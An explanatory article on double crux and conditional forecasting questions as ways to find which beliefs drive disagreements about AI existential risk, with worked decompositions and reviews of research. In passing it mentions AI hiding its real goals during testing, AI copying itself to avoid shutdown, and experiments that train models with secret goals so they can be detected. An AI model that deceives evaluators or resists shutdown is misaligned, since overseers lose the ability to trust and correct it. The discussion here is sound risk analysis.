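# Double crux and conditional questions: finding which belief drives a disagreement about AI risk

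## What it means for one belief to drive a disagreement about AI risk

Double crux and conditional questions are methods for finding the belief that drives a disagreement. Forecasters and AI researchers use them on the question of whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People who disagree about that usually disagree about much else, such as how fast the technology will advance and how well governments will react, so it is hard to tell which belief is responsible for the disagreement. A crux is a belief that, if you changed it, would change your mind about the disputed question. In a double-crux conversation, two people look together for a crux that they share but disagree about. In a conditional forecasting question, a respondent gives the probability of catastrophe assuming that some nearer event happens.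 In a counterfactual question, the respondent imagines a world that differs in one respect and answers for that world ("if takeoff were slow, what would your risk estimate be?").

### The estimates and the beliefs behind them

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The highest figure in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the other end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, and added that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

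Some of this spread arises because people define "doom" differently. Axios pointed out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Time spans also vary. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans*. That is a narrower outcome over a shorter period than most people have in mind when they give a p(doom), so he and Hinton were estimating different things. Comparing two people's estimates requires a fixed outcome and a fixed date. Below, U (for "ultimate question") stands for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100.

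Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguished slow, medium and fast takeoffs by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* summarizes his argument that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem. People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that AI will take over AI research, so each improvement will speed up the next. More recent work splits the process into finer steps. For example, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The interval between those dates is one measure of takeoff speed.

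Takeoff speed, or how fast AI improves after reaching human level, is easy to confuse with timelines, or when AI reaches that level. AI could reach human level in 2050 and far surpass it within six months, or reach it next year and then improve gradually for two decades. Informed people disagree widely about timelines. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of AI experts in which the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

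The evidence about the takeoff itself is also disputed. Lifland and colleagues rely most on an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that real research work is much messier than benchmark tasks and that AI's performance on it is falling further behind the forecasts every month.

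The other belief that comes up constantly is about the difficulty of alignment, which means keeping an AI system behaving according to human intentions and values as its abilities grow. People disagree about how hard this will be for systems much more capable than humans. Hubinger says that researchers do not yet have a plan for superintelligence, though he rates the risk from today's models as low. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

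How much takeoff speed affects someone's view of the risk depends on how hard they think alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is easy may see little danger even in a takeoff that lasts a few months, while someone who thinks it is close to impossible may see little benefit in ten extra years. Time matters most to people who think alignment is hard but solvable with years of work. Other beliefs also contribute to the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought skeptics of AI risk together with more worried experts, the skeptics tended to expect gradual change and the worried experts abrupt shifts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the two groups also differed over how well humanity can coordinate and how resilient the world is to catastrophe.

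Knowing which of these beliefs separates two people can help funders and policymakers. A funder can pay for better measurements of how much AI accelerates research if the belief is about takeoff speed, or for alignment experiments if it is about alignment difficulty. In policy, people who expect the same date can reach opposite conclusions. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also think that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. A minister who accepted the date but rejected both of those claims would have little reason to want a pause.

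### Weights and conditional risks

A conditional probability, written P(U|C), is the probability of U given that C happens. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of C. Public statements about AI risk often have this form. Christiano's best-known figure is that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). His overall estimate is lower because he expects the world to move more slowly than that.

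Suppose, to keep things simple, that takeoff must be either slow or fast. A catastrophe then happens either along with a slow takeoff or along with a fast one, and the two probabilities add up. This is the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(slow) × P(U|slow) + P(fast) × P(U|fast)

The overall risk is a weighted average of two conditional risks, and the weights are the person's probabilities for slow and fast takeoff. Two people can differ in the weights alone. If both put the risk at 0.1 after a slow takeoff and 0.8 after a fast one, but one gives slow takeoff a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.2, their totals are 0.17 and 0.66, and their beliefs about takeoff speed account for the whole difference. They can also agree about takeoff speed but differ in both conditional risks, in which case learning how fast takeoff will be would not make them agree. The two kinds of difference can also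 cancel out. Someone with a 0.8 probability of slow takeoff and risks of 0.1 after a slow takeoff and 0.6 after a fast one has a total of 0.20. Someone with a 0.4 probability of slow takeoff and risks of 0.05 and 0.3 has the same total, so comparing only the totals would not reveal their disagreement.

A person's overall risk estimate is an average of their estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is, so it cannot fall outside the range of those estimates. This limits how much a belief about speed can explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with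 AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If someone held exactly those two views and considered no other scenario, going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would add eight percentage points to their overall estimate, and nothing they learned about the pace alone could push it above 10%. The survey is only a rough guide here, because its scenarios describe how far AI has come by 2030, which is not the same as takeoff speed, and they leave out the middling cases.

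### The pessimist and the optimist

In most real disagreements, people differ in both the weights and the conditional risks, so the question is how much each difference contributes. The example below uses two invented people.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| P(slow) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| P(fast) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| P(U\|slow) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| P(U\|fast) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P(U) | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The pessimist's total is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81. The optimist's is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10. The gap is 0.71.

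Replacing the optimist's numbers with the pessimist's, one set at a time, shows how much of the gap comes from takeoff speed. With the pessimist's weights and the optimist's conditional risks, the total is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.225, a rise of 0.125. Replacing the conditional risks as well adds the remaining 0.585. The split depends on the order, though. If the conditional risks are replaced first, the total rises from 0.10 to 0.66, an increase of 0.56, and replacing the weights then adds 0.15. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the usual practice is to average the two results. Takeoff speed then accounts for (0.125 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.1375 of the gap, or about 19%, and the conditional risks account for 0.5725.

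Demographers call this the Kitagawa decomposition. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to explain the difference between two rates (Mori, Sugano and colleagues, 2011, *A Note on the Decomposition Technique of Economic Indices*). One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In the AI example, slow and fast takeoff correspond to the age groups.

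A shorter calculation gives the same result. The two people's probabilities of slow takeoff differ by 0.5. The pessimist considers a fast takeoff 0.30 more dangerous than a slow one, and the optimist considers it 0.25 more dangerous. Multiplying 0.5 by the average of those two figures gives 0.1375. A belief about takeoff can therefore explain a large part of a gap only if the two people are far apart on it and think speed makes a large difference to the danger.

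The pessimist expects a fast takeoff and the optimist a slow one. The optimist's risk estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.30 on becoming certain of a fast takeoff, and the pessimist's would fall from 0.81 to 0.60 on becoming certain of a slow one. Takeoff speed is therefore a double crux for them, but it explains less than a fifth of their disagreement. Their estimates would be 0.60 and 0.05 if both learned that takeoff would be slow, and 0.90 and 0.30 if both learned that it would be fast.

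An optimist and a pessimist about AI risk could bet on whether takeoff will be slow. Betting on the catastrophe itself is harder, since nobody could collect after an extinction. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if takeoff is slow, which the optimist thinks is 80% likely and the pessimist thinks is 30% likely. At a price of 55 cents, the optimist would gladly buy it and the pessimist would gladly sell it, each expecting to gain 25 cents. But after the bet was settled, the two could still disagree about the danger nearly as much as before.

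The same arithmetic applies to one person at two dates. In September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Infobae reports that over roughly the same two months, his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two thirds. If nothing else in his view had changed, his risk estimate could have risen from 4% to at most a little over 5%, and by that much only if he saw no risk without acceleration. Something else must explain the rest of the increase. He may have come to see an accelerating world as more dangerous, the later one-year window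 may matter, or "takeover" may cover more than "catastrophic loss of control". The published figures are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply, and Christiano calls any such figure the expression of a subjective opinion.

### What the conditional answers have to mean

The decomposition assumes that the conditional answers mean the same thing to both people. Each person's own total can be consistent without this assumption, but replacing the optimist's 0.05 with the pessimist's 0.6 makes sense only if both numbers are answers to the same question.

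The decomposition can show a disagreement where none exists if two people define "slow" takeoff differently. Suppose both give a takeoff of under two years a probability of 0.2 and a risk of 0.8, a takeoff of two to ten years a probability of 0.5 and a risk of 0.3, and anything longer a probability of 0.3 and a risk of 0.1. Both arrive at a total risk of 0.34. If the first person calls a takeoff slow when it lasts more than two years, they report a 0.8 probability of slow takeoff and a risk of 0.225 if it happens. If the second calls it slow only when it lasts more than ten years, they report 0.3 and 0.1. The decomposition would then attribute a difference of about 0.23 to takeoff speed and an equal difference in the opposite direction to the conditional risks.

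Forecasters have run into a similar problem with the weights. After the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its expert panel, a critic showed that the framing of one question had respondents predicting a panel's later collective judgment. Such a prediction can look just like a probability that the event itself will happen. The institute revised its report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

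Exact definitions can fix faults of that sort, but they help less when respondents differ in which of their other beliefs they revise. If both suppose that takeoff is slow, the optimist might also revise everything that a slow takeoff would be evidence about, including how hard alignment is and how competent governments are, while the pessimist changes only the speed. Some unknown part of the 0.5725 would then come from the two reading the question differently, and they would count that part as a disagreement about the danger.

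## Finding a shared crux in conversation: the double-crux technique

Double crux is a procedure for conversations in which two people can ask each other what they mean by "slow takeoff" and which of their other beliefs change when they imagine one. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and was teaching the technique by October 2015. Duncan Sabien, who directed CFAR's curriculum, wrote the public account that introduced double crux to most people, published in 2016 and 2017. He also wrote a version, *Double Crux*, for CFAR's handbook.

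Sabien observes that people usually argue about conclusions, although they disagree because of the assumptions and reasoning underneath. In an ordinary argument, each side has to guess what the other's view rests on and has a motive to hide what its own rests on. Someone might bury their real reason in a list of eleven, hoping that the opponent will waste time on the other ten. But people know what their own beliefs rest on better than their opponents do. If both want the truth more than they want to win, they can save a lot of effort by telling each other which arguments could change their minds.

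### The procedure

Sabien's account for CFAR lists four preconditions for double crux. Both people must be able to consider that they might be the one who is wrong. They must assume that the other person came to their view honestly, and believe that the question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it in practice. They also need some curiosity, if only about how the other person thinks. Ideally, both know the technique and have agreed to use it. One person can try it alone, but an angry opponent may see a polite request for underlying reasons as a trap.

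The two people begin by stating their disagreement. One may believe something that the other denies, or they may hold the same belief with different confidence, say 60% and 90%. They then make the disagreement concrete by defining their terms, attaching numbers and choosing specific cases. Some disagreements disappear at this point, which Sabien counts as a success. Sabien's handbook version gives the example of CIA analysts in the 1950s who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but turned out to have probabilities from 20% to 80% in mind.

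Next, each person looks for their own cruxes, preferably alone and on paper, so that neither copies the other. It helps to complete the sentence "I would stop believing this if...". They then compare lists, looking for a belief they disagree about that could change either person's mind. Sabien's example is about school uniforms. One person wants them because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks uniforms don't have this effect. The effect is a double crux if each person would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about it.

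People can be mistaken about what would change their minds, so the procedure includes a check. Each person spends some time imagining that they are wrong about the crux, and notices whether they hesitate to change their mind about the original question. If the crux passes this check but is still too vague to investigate, they treat it as a new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it, repeating this until they reach something they can look up or test.

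For Sabien, the two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the original question. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms reduce bullying, and should not if they don't. Taken strictly, these statements make the disputed claim true if and only if the crux is true, but the crux is easier to check. That would be valuable for AI risk, where nobody can check the disputed claim until it is too late.

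### A conversation about takeoff speed

Suppose Maya thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment will fail, and Tom thinks there is a 20% chance. By "fail" they both mean that, before 2100, developers permanently lose control of an AI far more capable than humans. They also agree to call a takeoff slow if it lasts at least ten years.

Maya and Tom write their lists separately. Maya writes that takeoff will last months, that a capable AI could hide its real goals during testing, and that companies will ignore warnings. Tom writes that takeoff will be slow, and that engineers will therefore see small failures and fix them before large ones happen. Takeoff speed is on both lists, so it looks like a double crux.

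"If you became convinced of slow takeoff, would you change your mind?" Tom asks. Maya says yes. He asks her to describe those ten years, and she imagines engineers finding faults in each new model and training them away. Then she notices that a model good at hiding its goals would pass all their tests. "I'd go down to 65%," she says. "I'd still expect it to fail." She asks Tom the reverse question. If he became convinced that takeoff would last six months, he would go up to 70%, because nobody would have time to fix anything. So takeoff speed is a crux for Tom but not for Maya.

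They turn to the belief that stopped Maya from changing her mind. Maya says she would drop to 30% if researchers could reliably detect hidden goals, even with a fast takeoff. Tom says he would rise to 60% if researchers could not, even with a slow takeoff, because engineers would spend the ten years fixing the wrong faults. This belief is a double crux, and researchers can test part of it. One team could train some models to have secret goals, and a second team could try to identify those models. Maya and Tom would still need to discuss whether the result applies to much more capable systems.

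If Maya had stopped at her first answer, they might have spent the evening discussing takeoff speed, which explains little of her pessimism. Even her 65% is hard to interpret, because she may have changed other beliefs while imagining the slow takeoff.

### How often do people share a crux?

Maya and Tom found a double crux because I gave them one.

Two people who disagree may have no double crux to find. Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, objected in October 2017 that on hard questions where reasonable people differ, cruxes are rare and double cruxes much rarer, because most considered beliefs rest on many considerations that each give some support.

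The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a pessimist starts from even odds and has ten independent reasons to expect a catastrophe, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together they give odds of about 58 to 1, or 98.3%. If she gives up any one of the ten, her odds fall to 38 to 1, or 97.5%, so none of them is a crux. Giving up five would still leave her at 88%. An optimist with ten equally strong reasons on the other side would be at 1.7%, and losing one would move him only to 2.5%, so he has no single crux either, even though the two disagree almost completely.

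Lewis added that a crux can matter more to one person than to the other. He had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but he thought Shulman could lose and reasonably keep a favourable view. People can also agree that something is evidence but disagree about how strong it is. Two researchers might both be worried by an experiment in which a model deceives its developers, but one might double their estimate of the risk while the other barely changes theirs.

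Lewis also proposed a test of whether people who name a crux really have one. If you would give up a belief on learning that its crux was false, it is inconsistent to be more confident in the belief than in the crux. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure of their supposed crux, that it would cause a recession, breaks this rule. He offered five-to-one odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would break it.

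The pessimist in the earlier table breaks it too. They are surer of catastrophe than of a fast takeoff, and they would still think catastrophe more likely than not if they became certain of a slow one. Takeoff speed is a crux for them only in the forecasters' looser sense of a question whose answer would move their estimate. Some defenders of double crux accepted the looser sense and suggested looking for whichever factor would shift the odds most. Lewis replied that "crux" then just means an important consideration. But for AI risk the looser sense is often the useful one, since the pessimist's fall from 81% to 60% matters even though it crosses no threshold. Using this sense requires people to say how far their estimates would move.

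Lewis preferred a method he had seen very good philosophers use. Each person offers their strongest considerations. They first discuss the ones most likely to change somebody's estimate, and move on when a topic stops being productive. They do not need to have any consideration in common. Lewis even thought a shared crux could be a warning sign, because if two people both give one consideration too much weight, settling it could make them agree on the wrong answer.

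Sabien replied that most people do not weigh evidence as carefully as Lewis supposed, and that they often have one consideration that far outweighs the rest, plus justifications added later. He said that workshop participants were surprised to find double cruxes about ten times as often as one would naively guess. He said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards abandoning it at 10% to 25%. Lewis agreed that the technique should not work if cruxes were as rare as he thought, so how often cruxes occur was arguably a double crux in their own disagreement about the technique.

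Eli Tyre, who developed and taught the technique at CFAR, pointed out that many considerations can depend on a single assumption. He has many reasons to believe that objects near him fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of them would become irrelevant if he learned that he was on the moon. Similarly, suppose that the pessimist's ten reasons are all findings about today's language models. If she became convinced that the first superhuman systems would work on entirely different principles, she would disregard all ten and return to 50%. Her assumption that those systems will resemble today's models is a crux, even though none of the ten findings is. Lewis's argument is therefore strongest when the considerations are independent, and people looking for a crux may do better to examine what their reasons have in common than to go through them one by one.

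Sabien also defended the technique as a way to train a habit. In his experience, telling people to be open-minded and collaborative did little, but people became more so without trying when they were looking for cruxes. Tyre likewise thought that most of the benefit came from asking "what would change my mind?" in ordinary conversations. Lewis answered that the habits then deserve the credit, and that people might acquire them more easily some other way.

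### Evidence from workshops and public attempts

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether double crux helps people agree or form more accurate beliefs. Sabien acknowledges in the handbook version that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". The existing evidence is a workshop survey, an informal comparison and a good deal of testimony.

For the survey, CFAR had workshop participants pair off, choose something they disagreed about and try the technique for about 20 minutes, with instructors available to help. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. That is within Sabien's range of 40% to 70%, but the participants chose their own topics, and nobody checked whether their cruxes would pass a test like Lewis's. Those who said they had found one rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10, against 7.56 for the rest. This difference is small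 and could easily have arisen because people who enjoyed the conversation were more willing to say it had succeeded. CFAR did not ask participants in the survey whether they had changed their minds.

The informal comparison took place at a single workshop, where Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the group while Sabien talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one requires. Sabien reported that the double-crux half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but he gave no figures. He also noted that only the double-crux half had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and that step alone might explain the result.

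Sabien also pointed to the several hundred people who had learned the technique at workshops, and complained that the harshest critics had mostly tried to learn it from text. He conceded that CFAR's written material was not enough to teach it. Lewis was unpersuaded, because ineffective medical treatments can also have many satisfied customers. Participants had often paid thousands of dollars to attend and may have enjoyed the company. Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases he could remember were between CFAR staff, who knew the technique and each other unusually well.

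The technique also spread little beyond people close to CFAR. In *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, Raymond Arnold thought this was partly because people who meet to practise it tend to agree already or find that they do not hold their opinions very strongly, while strangers online disagree constantly but do not trust each other enough. He also listed dozens of skills that the technique seems to need, from noticing your own defensiveness to turning vague beliefs into predictions, and each person must trust that the other has them. Some conversations turn to the question of what counts as evidence. Arnold suspected that this had happened between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose long-running disagreement about how suddenly AI will take off is one of the best known in the field.

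Commenters on Arnold's essay had similar trouble. One had twice tried to discuss a practical matter and ended up debating how to add up people's welfare, although both people in the discussion were utilitarians. Another replied that this was progress, since they now knew where they disagreed. A third thought the technique seldom applies, because most disagreements between reasonable people are either easy enough to settle by looking up the answer or too deep for any fact to settle.

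Several commenters asked for public examples. The most cited was a conversation that Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier held in front of an audience about the intellectual output of the community around CFAR. Readers had only Constantin's summary of it, and Lewis could not identify a double crux in that summary. Arnold took part in another public attempt, about whether a work of Harry Potter fan fiction belonged on a website's front page.

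Public examples about AI risk are even rarer. The closest are the moderated calls that the Forecasting Research Institute arranged between skeptics and concerned experts. Sabien, writing for CFAR, named existential risk as a subject on which double crux could help. Tyre, however, considered the technique best suited to people with similar goals who have a quick disagreement about what to do, which is very different from a dispute about the next 75 years of AI.

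### Language models as facilitators and test subjects

A skilled facilitator might make the technique easier, and language models are cheaper than people. In January 2024, a group from a residency run by Epistea released a GPT-based chatbot that guided two people through a double crux on Slack or Discord. According to *Announcing the Double Crux Bot*, it worked best when people were building something together, and less well on values or on "deeply technical or highly abstract topics", both of which are often involved in AI risk. The announcement includes no results on whether the bot helped. The developers shut down the hosted version in May 2025 but left the code public.

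AI mediators have done well in some related tasks. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, describes one experiment in which AI-facilitated discussion improved group consensus and another in which it made political conversations more civil. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played sellers in a dispute with a buyer over a refund, bad reviews and an apology, with or without a mediator. A seller can give up one of these to get another, but two people who disagree about takeoff speed have nothing comparable to trade. Consensus is also a poor measure of success here, since people can agree on a wrong estimate.

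The closest thing to a controlled test of crux-seeking used language models instead of people. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took 620 difficult exam questions on which two capable models had given different answers, one of them correct. In one condition, the models debated for five turns, each defending its original answer. In the other, which drew on double crux, they identified the crux of their disagreement at each turn and could switch to the other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer. It was right 62.1% of the time after the crux-seeking exchange and 49.2% of the time after the debate.

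This is encouraging, but it does not show that looking for cruxes caused the improvement. The crux-seeking models could change their answers and the debating models could not, which may account for much of the gap. Taking the original answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the crux-seeking exchange. The crux-seeking models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer, so most of its mistakes came from the two models agreeing on a wrong answer. Lewis saw this danger in shared cruxes. With more capable judges, Jiang and colleagues found that debate did about three points better.

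Double crux also assumes that people can tell which beliefs their conclusions depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on language models. A model read scouting reports on two basketball teams and listed the questions it expected forecasts of the game to depend on. It then made nine separate forecasts from the same reports, and the researchers extracted the factual questions on which those forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the prediction. They pooled the two sets of questions and grouped those with the same meaning. Across 59 games, only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both sets, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels showing which set each question came from were shuffled at random.

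The model therefore predicted its own cruxes worse than chance, and was at best marginally better at predicting its own than another model's. If people are similar, Sabien's claim that they have a great advantage in knowing their own beliefs is too optimistic, and Maya's mistaken first answer would be typical. But most of the models were small, and the researchers counted trivial and important cruxes equally. Reber and colleagues also note that a study with people would be needed to learn whether cruxes found this way help anyone make better forecasts. Their results do suggest having someone reason through a question several times to see what changes along with the answer, instead of only asking them for their cruxes.

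A model could still be useful by suggesting cruxes that neither person had thought of. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to propose questions whose answers would shift the odds on 293 prediction markets, and measured how far prices moved when the answers arrived. The best model's questions yielded 0.016 bits of information on average, compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random. One bit is enough to settle a question that starts at even odds. Scores correlated strongly with the models' general ability, so newer models will probably do better. Prediction markets settle within months, so researchers can check whether a proposed crux moved anyone's estimate, but for a catastrophe before 2100 they have to rely on what people say they would believe.

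## Writing conditional questions and measuring how much each one explains

People can say how an event would change their estimate of U only if they know exactly what counts as the event. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding informative events and writing precise questions about them. In this study, run for the Forecasting Research Institute from May 2022 to October 2023, researchers interviewed experts about what would change their minds, turned their responses into forecasting questions, and asked forecasters how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of U. Here U meant that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which excludes catastrophes with more survivors.

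A conditional tree starts from a person's current estimate of U. It splits at each event into two branches, one where the event happens and one where it does not, and each branch ends in a new estimate of U.

### From an interview to a question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions. They wanted a balance of high and low risk estimates, and of people who expected advanced AI soon and late. But they found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%, while only one put it below 1%. They included the superforecasters, who all put the risk below 10%, to offset this, but most of the events still came from people who were already worried.

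Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability for U and then brainstormed events that could happen by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely, because an event that almost certainly won't happen is little use as a crux. The interviewee picked the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new estimate of U supposing that it happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for 2050 and 2070, following one path of increasingly strong warning signs. On average, supposing that an event happened multiplied the interviewee's estimate by 1.89.

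Several experts said the exercise made them think in new ways. Even with the 10% rule, they tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. The interviewers regretted not asking how likely each event was, since that is one of the two factors that determine how informative a question is.

A team of writers then turned the events into questions that somebody could later answer yes or no. For example, one expert described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of their lives, and the response is inadequate. The final version leaves out the response, and the answer is yes if AI systems do any of five things by 2030, such as keeping at least 1% of a country's population from their money for a year or stopping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

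Another expert's event was AI doubling the rate of economic growth, one possible sign of a fast takeoff. The question writers required the US or EU economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, and software and information services to make up more than 15% of American output, compared with about 3% in 2020. Rich economies usually grow by 2% or 3% a year, so 15% growth is far more than a doubling. A forecaster who answers the written question may be responding to an event the expert never had in mind. "Slow takeoff" would be just as hard to define, because the writers would need a test for human-level AI, a test for AI far beyond it, and a minimum time between the two.

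The interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk below 1%, spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The researchers used both sets of judgments to choose 11 questions for a longer survey, and added two more later. They told the same eight superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question in that survey. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions.

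This selection may have thrown out some of the best questions. The colleagues' rankings of the 2030 questions were negatively correlated with the experts' ratings. As a check, the researchers had included a question about AI making purchases on its own, picked at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. It came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

### Value of information

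For each question, a forecaster gave P(C) and P(U|C), where C is the event in the question. The researchers combined these with the forecaster's overall P(U) to calculate the value of information (VOI), which measures how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve their forecast of U.

VOI is based on the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. In base 10, a forecaster who gave 80% to an outcome that occurred scores −0.097, and one who gave it 20% scores −0.699. Scores closer to zero are better.

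The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two forecasts of the same event. Suppose your forecast is q, and you learn something that makes p the right forecast. The divergence of p from q is the improvement in your log score that you should expect from switching to p:

KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero if the two forecasts are the same, and it grows faster and faster as they move apart. VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers to the question, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

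VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example. Their study is the one in which the institute had skeptics and concerned experts look for cruxes together. A forecaster puts U at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, the forecaster's estimate of U rises to 28%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 15.7%. The divergence is 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall, so

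VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

This number can be compared with the expected gain from the most informative thing the forecaster could learn, which is whether U itself will happen. They would have a 20% chance of improving their log score by 0.699 and an 80% chance of improving it by 0.097, which averages 0.217. The question about self-copying AI achieves 0.0045 / 0.217, or 2.08% of that maximum, so the forecaster expects the answer to remove about a fiftieth of their uncertainty about U. This is similar to the scores of the concerned experts' better questions in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The expected improvement of 0.0045 is about 0.015 bits, close to the average that Dai and colleagues found for the best language model's questions on prediction markets.

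We also need the percentage of the maximum to compare people with very different estimates. Someone who puts U at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so learning the truth about U would be worth only 0.0034 to them on average. For someone at 25%, it would be worth 0.244, about 70 times as much. Raw VOI would therefore make almost any question look more informative for the person at 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Raw VOI ranks these two moves the other way, with a divergence of 0.0002 for the first and 0.0015 for the second. The first move counts for more only when the divergence is expressed as a share of the maximum, at 4.9% against 0.8%.

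### How informative the questions were

McCaslin and colleagues compared their 13 questions with ten AI questions from public forecasting platforms, chosen mainly because many people had forecast on them. The superforecasters rated both sets, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the study's questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

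The platform questions were a weak baseline because nobody chose them for what their answers would indicate about extinction. They included whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether robots will meet the RoboCup organization's goal for football, which people find interesting for their own sake. A harder test would compare the interviews with a less laborious way of finding informative questions, such as asking the same experts to email a few.

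The result also reflects only the skeptics' judgment. The concerned experts rated two of the ten platform questions. One of these, whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, ranked third among the 13 questions they were given. The table gives the average percentage of maximum VOI for that question and for the highest-scoring questions in either group.

| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
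|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
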